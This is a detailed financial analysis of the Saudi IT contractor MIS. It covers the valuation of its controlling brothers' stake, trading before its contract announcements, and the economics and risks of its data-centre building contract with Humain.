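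They had recently become majority owners. In February 2024 Ibrahim held 8,100,330 shares (27.00%), according to *Ibrahim Al-Moammer*, a profile on the French financial data site Zonebourse. Khalid held 6,628,524 shares (22.10%) on the same date, according to the site's *Khalid Al-Moammer*. Together they had 49.10%, so they passed half at some point in the following 26 months. Ibrahim added almost 298,000 shares in that time and Khalid only 7,500. At the late March 2024 price of about 147 riyals, the added shares would have cost around 45 million riyals ($12 million).

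The April stakes are slightly out of date for an August calculation, but Bloomberg put the brothers' joint stake in August at just over 50%, so the total had probably changed little. Any transfer of shares between the brothers since April would change the split below but not the total.

### From shares to dollars

The table values each brother's shares at 325 riyals and converts the result at 3.75 riyals to the dollar.

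| | Ibrahim | Khalid | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in MIS | 27.99% | 22.12% | 50.11% |
| Value in riyals | 2,729 million | 2,157 million | 4,886 million |
| Value in dollars | $728 million | $575 million | $1,303 million |
| Share price needed for $1 billion | 447 riyals | 565 riyals | 249 riyals |

The joint stake was therefore worth $1.30 billion, about $100 million less than the fortune Bloomberg reported. It had more than doubled since the end of March 2024, when Zonebourse valued Ibrahim's shares at $317 million and Khalid's at $259 million, a total of $576 million. Khalid's stake alone was worth about that much in August 2026.

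The expansion added little to the fortune. The brothers' shares were already worth $1.22 billion on 24 August, at about 304 riyals each. They gained about $84 million over the next two days, when the hosting contract and the expansion were both in the news. The stake had passed $1 billion earlier in the summer, when the share price rose above 249 riyals, from 218 in late June.

### The missing $100 million

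Bloomberg published no breakdown of the $1.4 billion, so the source of the difference is not known. Bloomberg says its general method for the Billionaires Index is to value listed shares at the latest closing price and convert them to dollars at the current exchange rate. It estimates the value of private companies, often by comparing them with similar listed ones, and leaves out private holdings whose ownership it cannot verify. It also adds an estimate of the cash a person has kept from dividends and share sales, after tax, but makes no assumptions about personal debt.

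A total of $1.35 billion would round to $1.4 billion, so the unexplained gap may be as small as $47 million. Four things could account for it.

The $1.4 billion figure could reflect a higher share price. At the record of 338 riyals, the stake was worth $1.355 billion, just enough to round up. But that price did not last, the index normally uses closing prices, and the same article gives a market value based on 325 riyals, so it would have had to use two different prices.

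The dividends that MIS paid in 2025 and April 2026 come to 96 million riyals ($26 million) on the brothers' current holding, according to the amounts Saudi Exchange lists. The brothers will have received earlier dividends too. If MIS had paid out all its earnings from 2019 to 2024, their share would have been a little over 200 million riyals (about $55 million), but the company probably paid out less.

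The brothers' part of the 2019 listing came to roughly $35 million before costs. Adding this to the recent dividends and the value of their shares gives $1.36 billion, which rounds to Bloomberg's $1.4 billion. The brothers may no longer have all the cash from the listing. They have raised their stake by nearly four percentage points since then, and if they bought those shares instead of receiving them from relatives, they have spent a good part of the proceeds. They have also had seven years to spend or invest the rest.

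Zonebourse describes both brothers as partners in Saudi Industrial Gas and in Esri Saudi Arabia, the mapping company. The size of their stakes and the value of the companies are not public. Khalid's Saudi Exchange entry also lists a board seat at Basic Chemical Industries from 2016, which Zonebourse describes as a past position. A board seat does not show that he owns a significant part of the company.

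Cash from MIS is the simplest of these explanations, because the index normally counts it and the known amounts are about the right size. But this explanation does not fit the story's wording very well, since El Chmouri and Sazonov attributed the $1.4 billion to the brothers' stake of just over 50% and mentioned no other assets.

Neither brother is a billionaire on Bloomberg's total, whoever owns the part of it that the MIS shares don't account for. The largest fortune that rounds to $1.4 billion is just under $1.45 billion. At that total, Ibrahim would have about $875 million if everything above the value of the MIS shares were his, and Khalid would have about $720 million if it were all his instead. For Ibrahim's MIS shares alone to be worth a billion dollars, the share price would have to reach 447 riyals, 37% above the price in the story. Khalid would need a rise of 74%. Either man could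 own more than Bloomberg knows about.

### Why the brothers could not simply sell

The market in MIS shares is too small for the brothers to turn their paper wealth into cash quickly. On the April day shown in the Saudi Exchange profile, investors traded 23,558 shares worth about 4 million riyals.

Trading was busier by August, averaging about 18 million riyals a day in the 90 sessions before 25 August, according to figures in Al-Eqtisadiah. At that rate, the brothers' stake of 4.9 billion riyals equals about 265 days of trading, or more than a year of all trading in the company's shares. Selling steadily at a tenth of normal turnover would have taken them more than ten years. Faster selling would push the price down. News that the chairman and his deputy were selling might also do so, since investors could conclude that the two men thought the shares too expensive.

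The brothers could avoid the open market by selling a large block to an institution, usually at a discount. A buyer of the entire stake would gain control of MIS and might pay more than the market price. The $1.3 billion valuation is therefore not necessarily too high. The brothers could also borrow against their shares without selling any. It is not known whether they have done so. Because the index makes no assumptions about debt, such loans could make their real net worth lower than the published figure.

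MIS paid a dividend of 0.80 riyals a share for the last quarter of 2025. If it paid the same every quarter, the brothers would receive 48 million riyals ($13 million) a year, or about 1% of what their shares were worth in August.

The paper value also changes quickly. On 26 August their joint stake gained $67 million between the previous close and the day's peak, then lost $52 million of it as the price fell back to 325 riyals. Either amount equals several years of dividends at the current rate.

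### Trading before the announcements

Al-Eqtisadiah noted that MIS shares traded heavily on 25 August, the day before the company announced the expansion. The shares rose as much as 7.6% and closed 5.7% higher. Investors traded 85 million riyals' worth, 264% more than in the previous session and 362% more than the average of the previous 90 sessions.

The newspaper found a similar pattern before the 50 MW award in December 2025. In the last session before that announcement, trading was 318% higher than the day before and MIS's shares rose 2.8%. The Saudi market rose 0.4% in the same session, and the index for MIS's sector barely moved. This was probably the 23 December session, because Argaam reported the award at 4.11 pm that day, after the market had closed.

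The 318% jump in December exaggerates how unusual the trading was, because it is measured against an unusually quiet day, when about 3 million riyals' worth of shares changed hands. The December day's total of 12.8 million riyals was only 44% above the average of 8.9 million over the previous 90 sessions. Trading on the August day was more than four times the average, even though the average had doubled since December.

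Under the Saudi Capital Market Authority's rules on continuing obligations, a listed company must disclose material developments "immediately and without delay", including new contracts that bring in at least 5% of its annual revenue. Both awards were many times larger than that. MIS announced the December award on the day it received it and the August award a day after receiving it. The Capital Market Law also forbids people who learn inside information through family, business or a contract from trading on it or passing it to someone they expect to trade.

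MIS was already in the news, which is an obvious innocent explanation for the August trading. On 25 August itself, Mubasher reported that MIS had signed the five-year hosting contract with Humain. MIS usually publishes its announcements early in the day. All five in the Saudi Exchange profile from late April appeared between 7.48 and 9.48 in the morning, before trading opens at 10. If MIS kept to that habit, investors had fresh public news about its most important customer when the session began. They already knew about the June award, but the early signature could still have encouraged buyers.

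Humain was also in the news that week for agreeing to work with Microsoft to offer Allam, Humain's large language model, to customers, MENA Startup Digest reports. This is a weaker explanation because the deal had no direct connection with MIS. The news may also have come too late to affect trading on 25 August, since Al-Eqtisadiah's article about it is dated 26 August.

The shares had also been rising for months. In June they reached their highest price since listing, according to Argaam, and by the middle of August Mubasher was reporting new records on growing turnover. Investors who buy shares because they are rising can cause a rise like the one on 25 August without any news. Others may have bought because they expected further orders from Humain.

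The timing may also have been a coincidence, especially in December. MIS makes announcements often, including five between 31 March and 19 April 2026, so some of its busier trading days will fall just before one. Al-Eqtisadiah looked at only two awards. A fair test would compare trading before all of MIS's large contract awards, including those not preceded by unusual activity, with trading on ordinary days.

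The newspaper did not accuse anyone of trading on inside information and presented no evidence that anyone had. Its article gives the day MIS received the August letter but not the hour, so it is unclear whether the heavy trading came before or after the letter arrived. Turnover figures also do not show who was buying. The exchange and the Capital Market Authority can see which accounts traded on those two days, but they do not publish that information.

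## Work orders, results and what the contract can earn, September to December 2026

### The agreement of 19 September

MIS and Humain signed the 250 MW agreement on a Saturday, when the Saudi Exchange was closed, and investors could read about it before trading began on Sunday morning. Unlike in August, there was no session in which anyone could have traded on early knowledge of the signing.

The agreement makes MIS responsible for engineering, equipment purchases and construction, but it produces no revenue by itself. MIS told the exchange that the financial effect would begin only when it received work orders, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. The companies have not said whether Humain must order all 250 MW. The orders are therefore better evidence than the agreement of how much work MIS will do.

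On the same Sunday, MIS announced a three-year contract with the state data authority, SDAIA, to build a secure environment for a government computer system. The contract was worth 64.6 million riyals, which was a typical size for an MIS contract before Humain became a customer but less than 1% of the value of the Humain agreement.

### The $1.2 billion investment announced at LEAP

Earlier in September, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh, MIS had also announced a $1.2 billion (4.5 billion riyal) investment in its own data centre project, which would bring its total capacity to 192 MW. It was the largest of the day's announcements, which totalled about $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) in *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026).

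This investment has to recover its cost through rent, unlike the Humain contract. The Humain project is larger than 192 MW, so that figure cannot include all of it.

The investment probably runs through the data centre fund that MIS set up with Saudi Fransi Capital. The fund's first 32 MW and the 112 MW in its 2025 framework agreement total 144 MW, so the new target is 48 MW higher. However, the $1.2 billion is close to the cost of the framework's 112 MW alone, which would be about 4.7 billion riyals at the price of the fund's November 2025 order. Some of the money may therefore be for work that MIS had already announced.

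MIS could not pay for the plan alone. The sum is 13 times the company's equity at the end of 2025 and 18 times its investments, which its chief executive had put at 250 million riyals in an interview with Argaam the previous November. Most of the money would have to come from the fund's other investors or lenders. The ministry gave no completion date and did not say how MIS would finance the plan.

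### The work orders

MIS received its first work order from Humain at the start of October and told investors to expect more. Al-Eqtisadiah's *MIS Receives Two Work Orders from Humain Worth Over 270%* (2026) reports that two more arrived on Saturday 10 October. MIS called them numbers 3 and 4, so Humain must have issued a second order by then, but its value and terms are unclear.

| Order | Date | Value, share of 2025 revenue | Value with tax (million riyals) | Term | Effect on accounts from |
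|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported 4 October | over 148% | 1,883 | 12 months under the March contract | Q2 2026 |
| 2 | By 10 October | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | 10 October | over 135% | 1,718 | 16 months | Q4 2026 |
| 4 | 10 October | over 135% | 1,718 | 16 months | Q4 2026 |

The orders reported in October are almost certainly instalments of the 8.77 billion riyals announced in August, not additional business. On 11 October, Al-Eqtisadiah still gave the value of the whole contract as 689% of MIS's 2025 revenue. If the orders had been extra, that figure or the 250 MW should have gone up.

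The amounts also fit, since one order of 148% and four of 135% come to 688%. But this test assumes the values of two orders, number 2 and a fifth that Humain may not yet have issued. If number 2 was small, for example for preparing sites, Humain would still have more than one order to issue, though this would change only how it had divided the contract.

The three orders with known values total 61% of the contract, or 5.3 billion riyals including tax. If the second order was the same size as the two that followed, Humain had ordered about 80% of the work by 10 October, or 200 of the 250 MW, leaving about 1.7 billion riyals. On the day of the Bloomberg story, six weeks earlier, the companies had signed for only the first 50 MW.

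### How quickly the money could come in

The two orders of 10 October are worth about 3 billion riyals excluding tax. Spread evenly over the 16-month term, they would bring in 187 million riyals a month until early 2028, or 2.24 billion in 2027. A second order on the same terms would raise the 2027 figure to about 3.4 billion, compared with total revenue of 1.27 billion in 2025.

Contractors usually record construction revenue as the work progresses, with little in the early months, so much of the contract's revenue could shift from late 2026 to the second half of 2027.

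MIS would also be building on a scale it has never attempted. Even the first centres for its data centre fund, which were much smaller, seem to have run late. MIS now has orders for about 150 MW, and probably 200, to complete in less than two years. Construction contracts commonly make the builder pay for delays, but neither company has published the terms of this one.

Humain's two orders of 10 October would make up 64% of MIS's sales in 2027, even if the rest of the business brought in as much as the whole company did in 2025. Before MIS listed in 2019, its largest customer accounted for less than 6% of sales.

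### Third-quarter results

MIS's profit fell to 20.8 million riyals in the third quarter of 2026 despite the new work, according to Argaam's *MIS Earns 76.42 Million Riyals in the First Nine Months of 2026*. Mubasher's *Al Moammar Information Systems Co. (MIS) announces its Interim Financial results* reports a profit of 25.1 million riyals on revenue of 280 million a year earlier. Profit for the first nine months fell 16%, from 91.2 million to 76.4 million riyals.

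As in the first half, ordinary profit may have risen even though total profit fell, because large investment gains had raised the 2025 total. Without the items that Argaam classes as unusual, MIS earned 18.6 million riyals in the third quarter of 2025 and 44.8 million in the first nine months. If MIS had no such gains in 2026, its ordinary profit grew by 11% in the quarter and 71% over the nine months.

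Even so, the third-quarter profit is hard to reconcile with a large and profitable building project. If work proceeded at an even pace, the first 50 MW would bring in about 410 million riyals of revenue a quarter. At a net margin of 10%, that would have added 41 million riyals to the quarter's profit, twice what MIS earned in total. At 3.9%, the company's net margin in 2025 before unusual items, it would have added 16 million, and less than 5 million would have come from the rest of the business.

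The simplest explanation is again a slow start to construction, but thin margins on the work, higher interest costs or a weak quarter in MIS's other business could have had the same effect. Profit alone is not enough to tell these causes apart. The results are not evidence against the expansion, because the orders of 10 October affect the accounts only from the fourth quarter.

MIS needs a profit of 19.6 million riyals in the fourth quarter of 2026 to match its full-year 2025 profit. It made a loss in the fourth quarter of 2023 and a profit of less than 5 million riyals in each of the next two fourth quarters. A good result in 2026 would therefore be the first clear sign that the Humain work is adding to MIS's profits.

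### The share price after August

On 11 October Al-Eqtisadiah put MIS's market value at more than 9 billion riyals, or more than 300 riyals a share, close to the August price of 325. The newspaper published the figure before trading opened that morning, so it does not show how investors responded to the two new orders. The brothers still held just over half of the company, a stake worth at least $1.2 billion.

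Few analysts seem to follow MIS, so there is no broad consensus on what its shares are worth. When the company published its 2025 results, Argaam listed only one forecast for fourth-quarter profit. That forecast, from the brokerage U-Capital, was 7 million riyals, which was more than 2 million too high.

A rough comparison is 2021, when MIS was setting up its fund and investors also paid a high price for its data centre plans. The table derives past share prices from Argaam's ratios and adjusts them for the bonus shares MIS issued later.

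| | Share price (riyals) | Profit over the previous 12 months (million riyals) | Price as a multiple of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 64 | 81 | 24 |
| September 2021 | 140 | 55 | 76 |
| December 2022 | 93 | 96 | 29 |
| June 2023 | 155 | 170 | 27 |
| October 2026 | over 300 | 81 | over 110 |

The fund cannot explain all of the rise in 2021, because the shares had already reached about 100 riyals by the end of March, before MIS announced the fund. Investors who bought in September 2021 were right to expect higher profits. By June 2023 MIS was earning three times as much, and construction for the fund had become its largest source of revenue. But their shares had risen only 11%, because the price they paid already reflected this growth.

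If investors again valued MIS at 27 times its profit, it would have to earn about 330 million riyals a year to be worth 9 billion. That is four times what it earned in the 12 months to September 2026. A higher multiple would be reasonable if profits were still growing quickly, and a lower one if investors expected the building work to run out.

### What margin to expect

The profit on the Humain contract depends mostly on its margin, which MIS has not disclosed. The company's overall net margin was 3.9% in 2025, before unusual items, and 6.1% in the first half of 2026, the most recent figure available. The 2026 figure may include investment gains.

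Building data centres seems to leave a smaller gross margin than MIS's other work. In Argaam's quarterly figures from the start of 2023 to September 2025, MIS's gross margin was between 16% and 21% in the four quarters when the data sector brought in more than 45% of revenue. It was between 22% and 30% in the other five quarters of 2024 and 2025. The pattern is loose, since margins were also low in the second half of 2023, when data centre sales were lower. But MIS had 127 million riyals more revenue from data centres in the first quarter of 2025 than in the third, and slightly less gross profit.

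A lower gross margin need not mean a lower net margin. MIS would not need a second board or finance department to build for Humain, so its overheads should grow more slowly than its sales. This appears to have happened in early 2023, when data centre revenue was at its peak. In the first quarter, the gross margin was only 17.5%, but the net margin was 10.6%, and it rose to 13.3% in the second quarter.

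A margin of 10% is therefore possible. But the write-downs later in 2023 were almost as large as the first half's profit, and the full-year net margin was only 1%.

### What shareholders would get

The next table applies different margins to the contract's 7.62 billion riyals of revenue, excluding tax. The highest, 17.5%, is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes the gross margin of early 2023 and no additional overheads, interest or bad debts.

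| Net margin | Profit on the whole contract (million riyals) | Per share (riyals) | Brothers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (2025, before unusual items) | 297 | 10 | $40 million |
| 6.1% (first half of 2026) | 466 | 16 | $62 million |
| 10% (close to early 2023) | 762 | 25 | $102 million |
| 17.5% (upper limit) | 1,334 | 44 | $178 million |

MIS would earn these profits over about two years, possibly longer if Humain delays the last part of the work. It would probably keep some of the money to finance construction instead of paying it out as dividends.

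MIS's market value had risen by far more than this. Its shares began 2026 at 173 riyals, according to Saudi Exchange, and their rise to 325 by 26 August added about 4.6 billion riyals. The profit on the contract would be about a tenth of that increase at a 6.1% margin, a sixth at 10%, and less than a third even at the upper limit. For the contract alone to justify the increase, MIS would have to keep 60% of everything Humain pays it before tax.

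The brothers' shares gained about $610 million on paper between the start of the year and 26 August. That is about ten times their part of the profit on the whole contract, which would be about $62 million at the 2026 margin.

MIS has other data centre work, but not enough for its profits to match the rise in its market value. If it also earned 10% on the fund's 72 MW order, it would make another 300 million riyals. Together with a 10% margin on the Humain contract, that would still be less than a quarter of the rise.

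Investors must therefore have been paying for business that MIS had yet to win. At 27 times profit, an extra 4.6 billion riyals of market value requires about 170 million riyals of extra profit a year. MIS could earn that by building about 90 MW a year at a 6.1% margin, or nearly 60 MW at 10%, if it charged Humain's price for the expansion. It would have to keep doing so after early 2028, when the orders of 10 October are due to end.

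Alvarez & Marsal forecasts that Saudi Arabia will add 590 MW by 2030, or roughly 150 MW a year. MIS would have to build between two fifths and three fifths of that, a large share of the market. The forecast may prove too low, since Humain's own plans are larger, and rent from the centres announced at LEAP could provide steadier profits than construction. Both are plausible, but an investor who bought at 325 riyals needed one of them, or something similar, to happen.

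### Paying suppliers before Humain pays

Because MIS pays for equipment and labour before its customers pay, even a profitable project could leave it short of cash. If the work proceeded at an even pace with a gross margin of 17.5%, the two orders of 10 October would cost MIS about 154 million riyals a month, and the 221 million riyals in cash it held at the end of 2025 would cover six weeks. If Humain paid three months after MIS had paid for the work, MIS would need about 460 million riyals to cover the gap, or nearly 700 million if the second order was on the same terms. Both amounts are more than its equity at the end of 2025.

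The gap may be much smaller, because customers often pay contractors part of the price in advance to cover the first equipment orders, and suppliers may give MIS time to pay. If Humain made a large advance payment, MIS could even start the project with more cash than it had before. The companies have not published the payment schedule, so outside shareholders cannot tell how large the gap will be.

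Without such terms, MIS could report growing sales and profits from Humain while its debts grew. In 2023 and 2024, its operations used more cash than they brought in.

### Late payment and bad debts

Late payment would also reduce MIS's reported profit. Accounting rules require a company to estimate how much customers will fail to pay and to deduct that amount from profit before any of them defaults. This estimate, called a provision, usually rises when bills become overdue. In 2025, MIS's provisions rose by more than the profit it made from its ordinary business that year.

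The 2023 write-down equalled 6.4% of that year's revenue. The same percentage loss on the Humain contract would be about 490 million riyals, more than the expected profit at a 6.1% margin and more than MIS's equity at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the earlier losses may have built up over several years and across many customers.

Humain, a state-owned company launched by the crown prince, is much less likely to default than an ordinary private company, so late payment is the more realistic danger. When MIS had many customers, it could use money from one to cover a late payment by another. In 2027, no other customer is likely to be large enough to cover a late payment by Humain.

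Work orders limit this risk somewhat, because MIS does not have to begin the whole 250 MW at once. If Humain stopped paying for one order, MIS could hold off on accepting or starting the next. But Humain issued two large orders on the same day, so MIS could have a lot of unpaid work in progress before a problem became obvious.

### Borrowing or issuing shares

Companies usually cover such a gap with bank loans. MIS already had debts of about 1.4 billion riyals, judging by its cash at the end of 2025 and the valuation figures Argaam published with the annual results. Borrowing another 460 million riyals for a year at an illustrative interest rate of 6% would cost about 28 million riyals, more than the company's profit in the third quarter of 2026.

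The alternative is to sell new shares, which would be unusually attractive at the present price. At 300 riyals each, selling 1.5 million would raise 450 million riyals. That would more than double MIS's equity from the end of 2025 but increase the number of shares by only 5%.

The brothers have a reason to be reluctant, since selling as few as 70,000 new shares to others would end their majority. If outsiders bought all those shares, the brothers' joint stake would fall from 50.1% to 47.7%. They could keep their majority by buying half of the new shares, but in an issue of 450 million riyals that would cost them about $60 million. With slightly less than half, they would probably still control MIS, as they did between the 2019 listing and their recent purchases.

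There is no good evidence that MIS has issued shares for the project. The half-year profit per share reported by Argaam and the market value in the Bloomberg story both correspond to 30 million shares. In September Al-Eqtisadiah gave the company's share capital as 500 million riyals, which would mean 50 million shares at their nominal value of 10 riyals, but this is probably an error. To add 20 million shares by 20 September, MIS would have had to obtain the approvals and complete the issue in less than four weeks.

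## Whether Humain can keep ordering data centres

The work orders that MIS received in October 2026 should keep it busy until early 2028. After that, MIS will need to build roughly 60 to 90 MW a year to justify the price its shares reached in August, and Humain is the most likely source of that work. The orders will continue only if Humain can pay for more buildings and fill them with computers, and only if it keeps choosing MIS to build them.

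### Humain's owners and targets

The PIF launched Humain in May 2025 and was its only owner until 1 November 2026, when the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49%, leaving the PIF with 51%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is putting about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash into Humain during 2026, along with computing and digital assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). The cash goes to Humain rather than to the PIF, so Humain can spend it on data centres.

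Humain, MIS's largest customer, now has a second wealthy owner in Aramco. But Aramco, which agreed in the summer to lease data centre space from MIS, now plans to use Humain's infrastructure for AI in its own operations. It could eventually rent from Humain some of what it would otherwise have rented from MIS.

In September 2026, Humain was planning 1.9 gigawatts (GW), or 1,900 MW, of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). Two months later, the announcement of the Aramco deal gave a higher 2030 target of 3 GW, without explaining the increase. The difference may come from the assets Aramco is contributing or from a broader way of counting.

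### How much was running

Very little of this capacity was running by the autumn of 2026. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, had said a year earlier that its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The AI cloud Humain launched in September 2026 had 1.1 MW in operation, according to Ismail (2026) in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*. Humain planned to expand it to 35.1 MW by 2027, about a seventh of the capacity MIS is due to build.

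Besides the cloud, Humain had computers with chips from the American company AMD running by the end of August, though AMD (2026) did not give the size of the installation. Even so, the two sites probably opened late or with much less equipment than Amin had promised.

Humain, AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco plan to install up to another 250 MW through a joint venture, starting in the second half of 2027, and up to 1 GW by 2030. Humain is also planning a 250 MW data centre with the American cloud company Together AI, according to *HUMAIN, Together AI to build new 250 MW data center in Kingdom* (Gad, 2026).

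Adding these plans together could count the same capacity more than once, because some are for computers and others are for buildings. AMD's 250 MW of computers could go into the data centres that MIS is building, which should be ready at about the right time, or into the one planned with Together AI. No company has said which computers will go into the MIS buildings.

### Chips and export licences

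Humain needs the US government's permission to import most of the chips for its data centres. Its first order was for 18,000 Nvidia chips. A Saudi regulator had approved the purchase by August 2025, but Amin said it also needed US approval, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the export of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Fortune (2025) reported. The newsletter Middle East AI News puts the limit at 70,000 for Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 together. Those chips alone would not fill the MIS project. Humain and Nvidia originally planned 500 MW of capacity for several hundred thousand chips. If that means at least 300,000, the two companies' 70,000 chips would need less than 120 MW between them.

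Humain's plans are much larger. Humain and Nvidia have announced plans for up to 600,000 chips over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. AMD has agreed to supply another 500 MW of computing over five years, and the chipmaker Qualcomm 200 MW. US export controls apply to these companies too.

Washington recently moved the United Arab Emirates into A:5, a group of countries that face lighter export controls, and G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 unless its structure changes. Saudi Arabia was not in the group in September. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

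Aramco's investment is unlikely to help Humain get chips. Aramco is a Saudi company, and Fortune noted in 2025 that it had spoken openly about using AI models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. If chips ran short, Humain would still have to pay for the buildings it has already ordered, but it would have less reason to order more.

### Where the money comes from

The table shows the main sources of money that Humain has announced or that journalists have reported, converted to riyals where necessary.

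| Source | Amount (billion riyals) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | 9.9 | Cash, to be paid during 2026 |
| National Infrastructure Fund | up to 2.5 | Loans agreed in November 2026 |
| New fund for outside investors | 9.4 | Planned in September 2026 |
| AirTrunk, a data centre developer | about 11 | Initial joint investment announced in October 2025 |
| Sale of shares to the public | unknown | Planned by 2029, in Riyadh and New York |

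In January 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, outlined up to $1.2 billion in financing for 250 MW of Humain's data centres, and the first two loans, worth up to $667 million, were announced on 9 November, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

Neither loan seems to pay for the kind of building that MIS constructs. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that one loan, of up to 1.1 billion riyals, is for chips and their installation, enough for about 25 MW. The other, of up to 1.4 billion, is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW. The companies have not said how much Humain has drawn.

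The chip loan works out at 44 million riyals per megawatt. As a rough guide, chips for 250 MW would therefore cost about 11 billion riyals, or more if the loan covers only part of the price. MIS's work adds 8.77 billion riyals, so Humain would need about 20 billion riyals for the whole project.

Aramco's cash is enough to pay MIS for all 250 MW, but not to buy the chips as well. Even with both loans, Humain would have 12.4 billion riyals, excluding any further money from the PIF. The fund for outside investors would just about close the gap if Humain raised the full amount and spent it all on this project. Humain has also hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a package of at least 20 billion riyals, according to *Humain Secures 20 Billion Riyals Financing for 2GW Riyadh Data Centers*, a page on the news aggregator Rallies. The headline is misleading because Humain had not yet raised the money.

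### The size of the project and of the market

Alvarez & Marsal's *Financing Saudi Arabia’s Data Center Build-Out* (2026) counts about 40 existing data centres and forecasts growth in capacity from 410 MW to 1 GW by 2030. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) gives a higher official figure for present capacity of more than 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021.

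| Compared with | Capacity (MW) | MIS project's 250 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi capacity, Alvarez & Marsal | 410 | 61% |
| Saudi capacity, official figure | 467 | 54% |
| Forecast Saudi capacity in 2030 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Humain's target for 2030 | 3,000 | 8% |
| Humain's planned Riyadh campus | 6,000 | 4% |

The first comparison may exaggerate the project's size. Alvarez & Marsal count only the power that reaches the computers, known as the IT load, and MIS may also be counting the power for cooling. The price suggests that it could be, because Humain is paying MIS about $8 million per megawatt for the expansion, excluding tax, while the consultancy's international benchmark is $11 million to $14 million per megawatt of IT load for a data centre without its computers. The consultancy says Saudi costs may be at the lower end of that range.

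The National Infrastructure Fund asks borrowers to aim for data centres that draw no more than 1.4 watts in total for each watt that reaches a computer. If the MIS centres run at exactly that ratio and the 250 MW is total power, their IT load is about 180 MW. The price of the expansion then rises to $11.2 million per megawatt, within the benchmark, and the project would equal about 44% of existing Saudi capacity. Alternatively, Humain may be buying some of the equipment itself, or MIS may have accepted a low price, which would help it win orders but leave less profit on each.

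### The Riyadh campus

The 6 GW campus would have 24 times the capacity of the MIS project. Humain plans to build it in six 1 GW parts on 24 square kilometres about 130 km east of Riyadh, according to MEED Projects' *Humain* (2026), an entry in a database of construction projects. The entry lists an estimated cost of $48 billion and a completion date of November 2029. In May 2026 it showed no progress on construction.

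The campus estimate is $8 million per megawatt, almost the same as the price of MIS's expansion before tax. MIS's price is therefore not unusual for Humain, though the database's estimate is rough and may not cover the same work.

The first large job on the campus is infrastructure, including roads, substations, sewers and fibre-optic lines. Humain invited proposals for it in the spring, according to MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026). MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that Humain had chosen a contractor by 24 September. The job is mostly heavy civil engineering and electrical work, which is a poor fit for MIS's background. The data centre buildings would suit MIS better, but the infrastructure has to come first. A single 1 GW plot would also be four times the size of MIS's current project.

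### Who else gets the work

Humain depends on MIS much less than MIS depends on Humain. Center3, STC's data centre subsidiary, has built nearly half the data centres in the country, according to El Chmouri and Sazonov. Humain owns 51% of its joint venture with Center3.

The venture was awarding work by October, after the delay in the summer. Egypt's Hassan Allam Construction and India's Sterling & Wilson won a contract worth an estimated 750 million riyals ($200 million) to build the first phase of a data centre in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). This phase has an IT load of 16.2 MW and should take 16 months, as should the two orders MIS received that month for far more capacity. A second phase would bring the centre to 50 MW.

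The contract costs about $12 million per megawatt of IT load. Small projects usually cost more per megawatt, so the two foreign contractors are not necessarily more expensive than MIS. But Humain and its partner were willing to hire them while MIS was working on a much larger project, perhaps because MIS had as much work as it could handle.

Other developers build data centres and rent them to Humain. DataVolt, a Saudi developer, has signed Humain up for 36 of the 44 MW at a site in eastern Riyadh, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The two companies have also started building 100 MW of capacity at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, due to be finished in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). AirTrunk, owned by the investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, will finance, build and operate data centres with Humain, according to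 Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025).

MIS could work for these developers as a contractor, but they will choose their own builders. Renting also lets Humain expand without paying for construction in advance, which is attractive to a company short of cash. If Humain rents more of its future capacity, it could reach its targets while ordering fewer design-and-build projects from MIS.

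Some of the work on MIS's project goes to Edarat, in which MIS kept a stake of about 30% after its 2024 sale. Edarat has a $52.7 million contract to design and supervise the 200 MW expansion, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is about 3% of the expansion's price.

### How Humain chooses contractors

The campus tender is the best evidence of how Humain selects builders. It used early contractor involvement, in which companies propose designs and construction methods before the client has settled the details. Humain then picks one team to carry out the work. The engineering firms Hatch and Egis and the property consultancy JLL advised Humain.

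It is unclear whether MIS had to compete in this way for the 50 MW project or for its expansion. Humain's decision to give MIS another 200 MW suggests that it was satisfied, but is little evidence of the quality of the finished product, because MIS had signed the first contract less than six months earlier and had not completed any of the buildings. Keeping the same contractor also saves the time a new tender would take, which may have mattered to a company already behind schedule.

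### The 20% aim

MIS's chief executive, Abdullah Al Ghamdi, told Argaam that the company aims to win 20% of opportunities to build data centres. Alvarez & Marsal expects Saudi Arabia to add about 620 MW of capacity by 2030. A fifth of that is 124 MW, half of what Humain has already agreed to buy from MIS, so Al Ghamdi must have had a larger market in mind or been talking only about future contracts.

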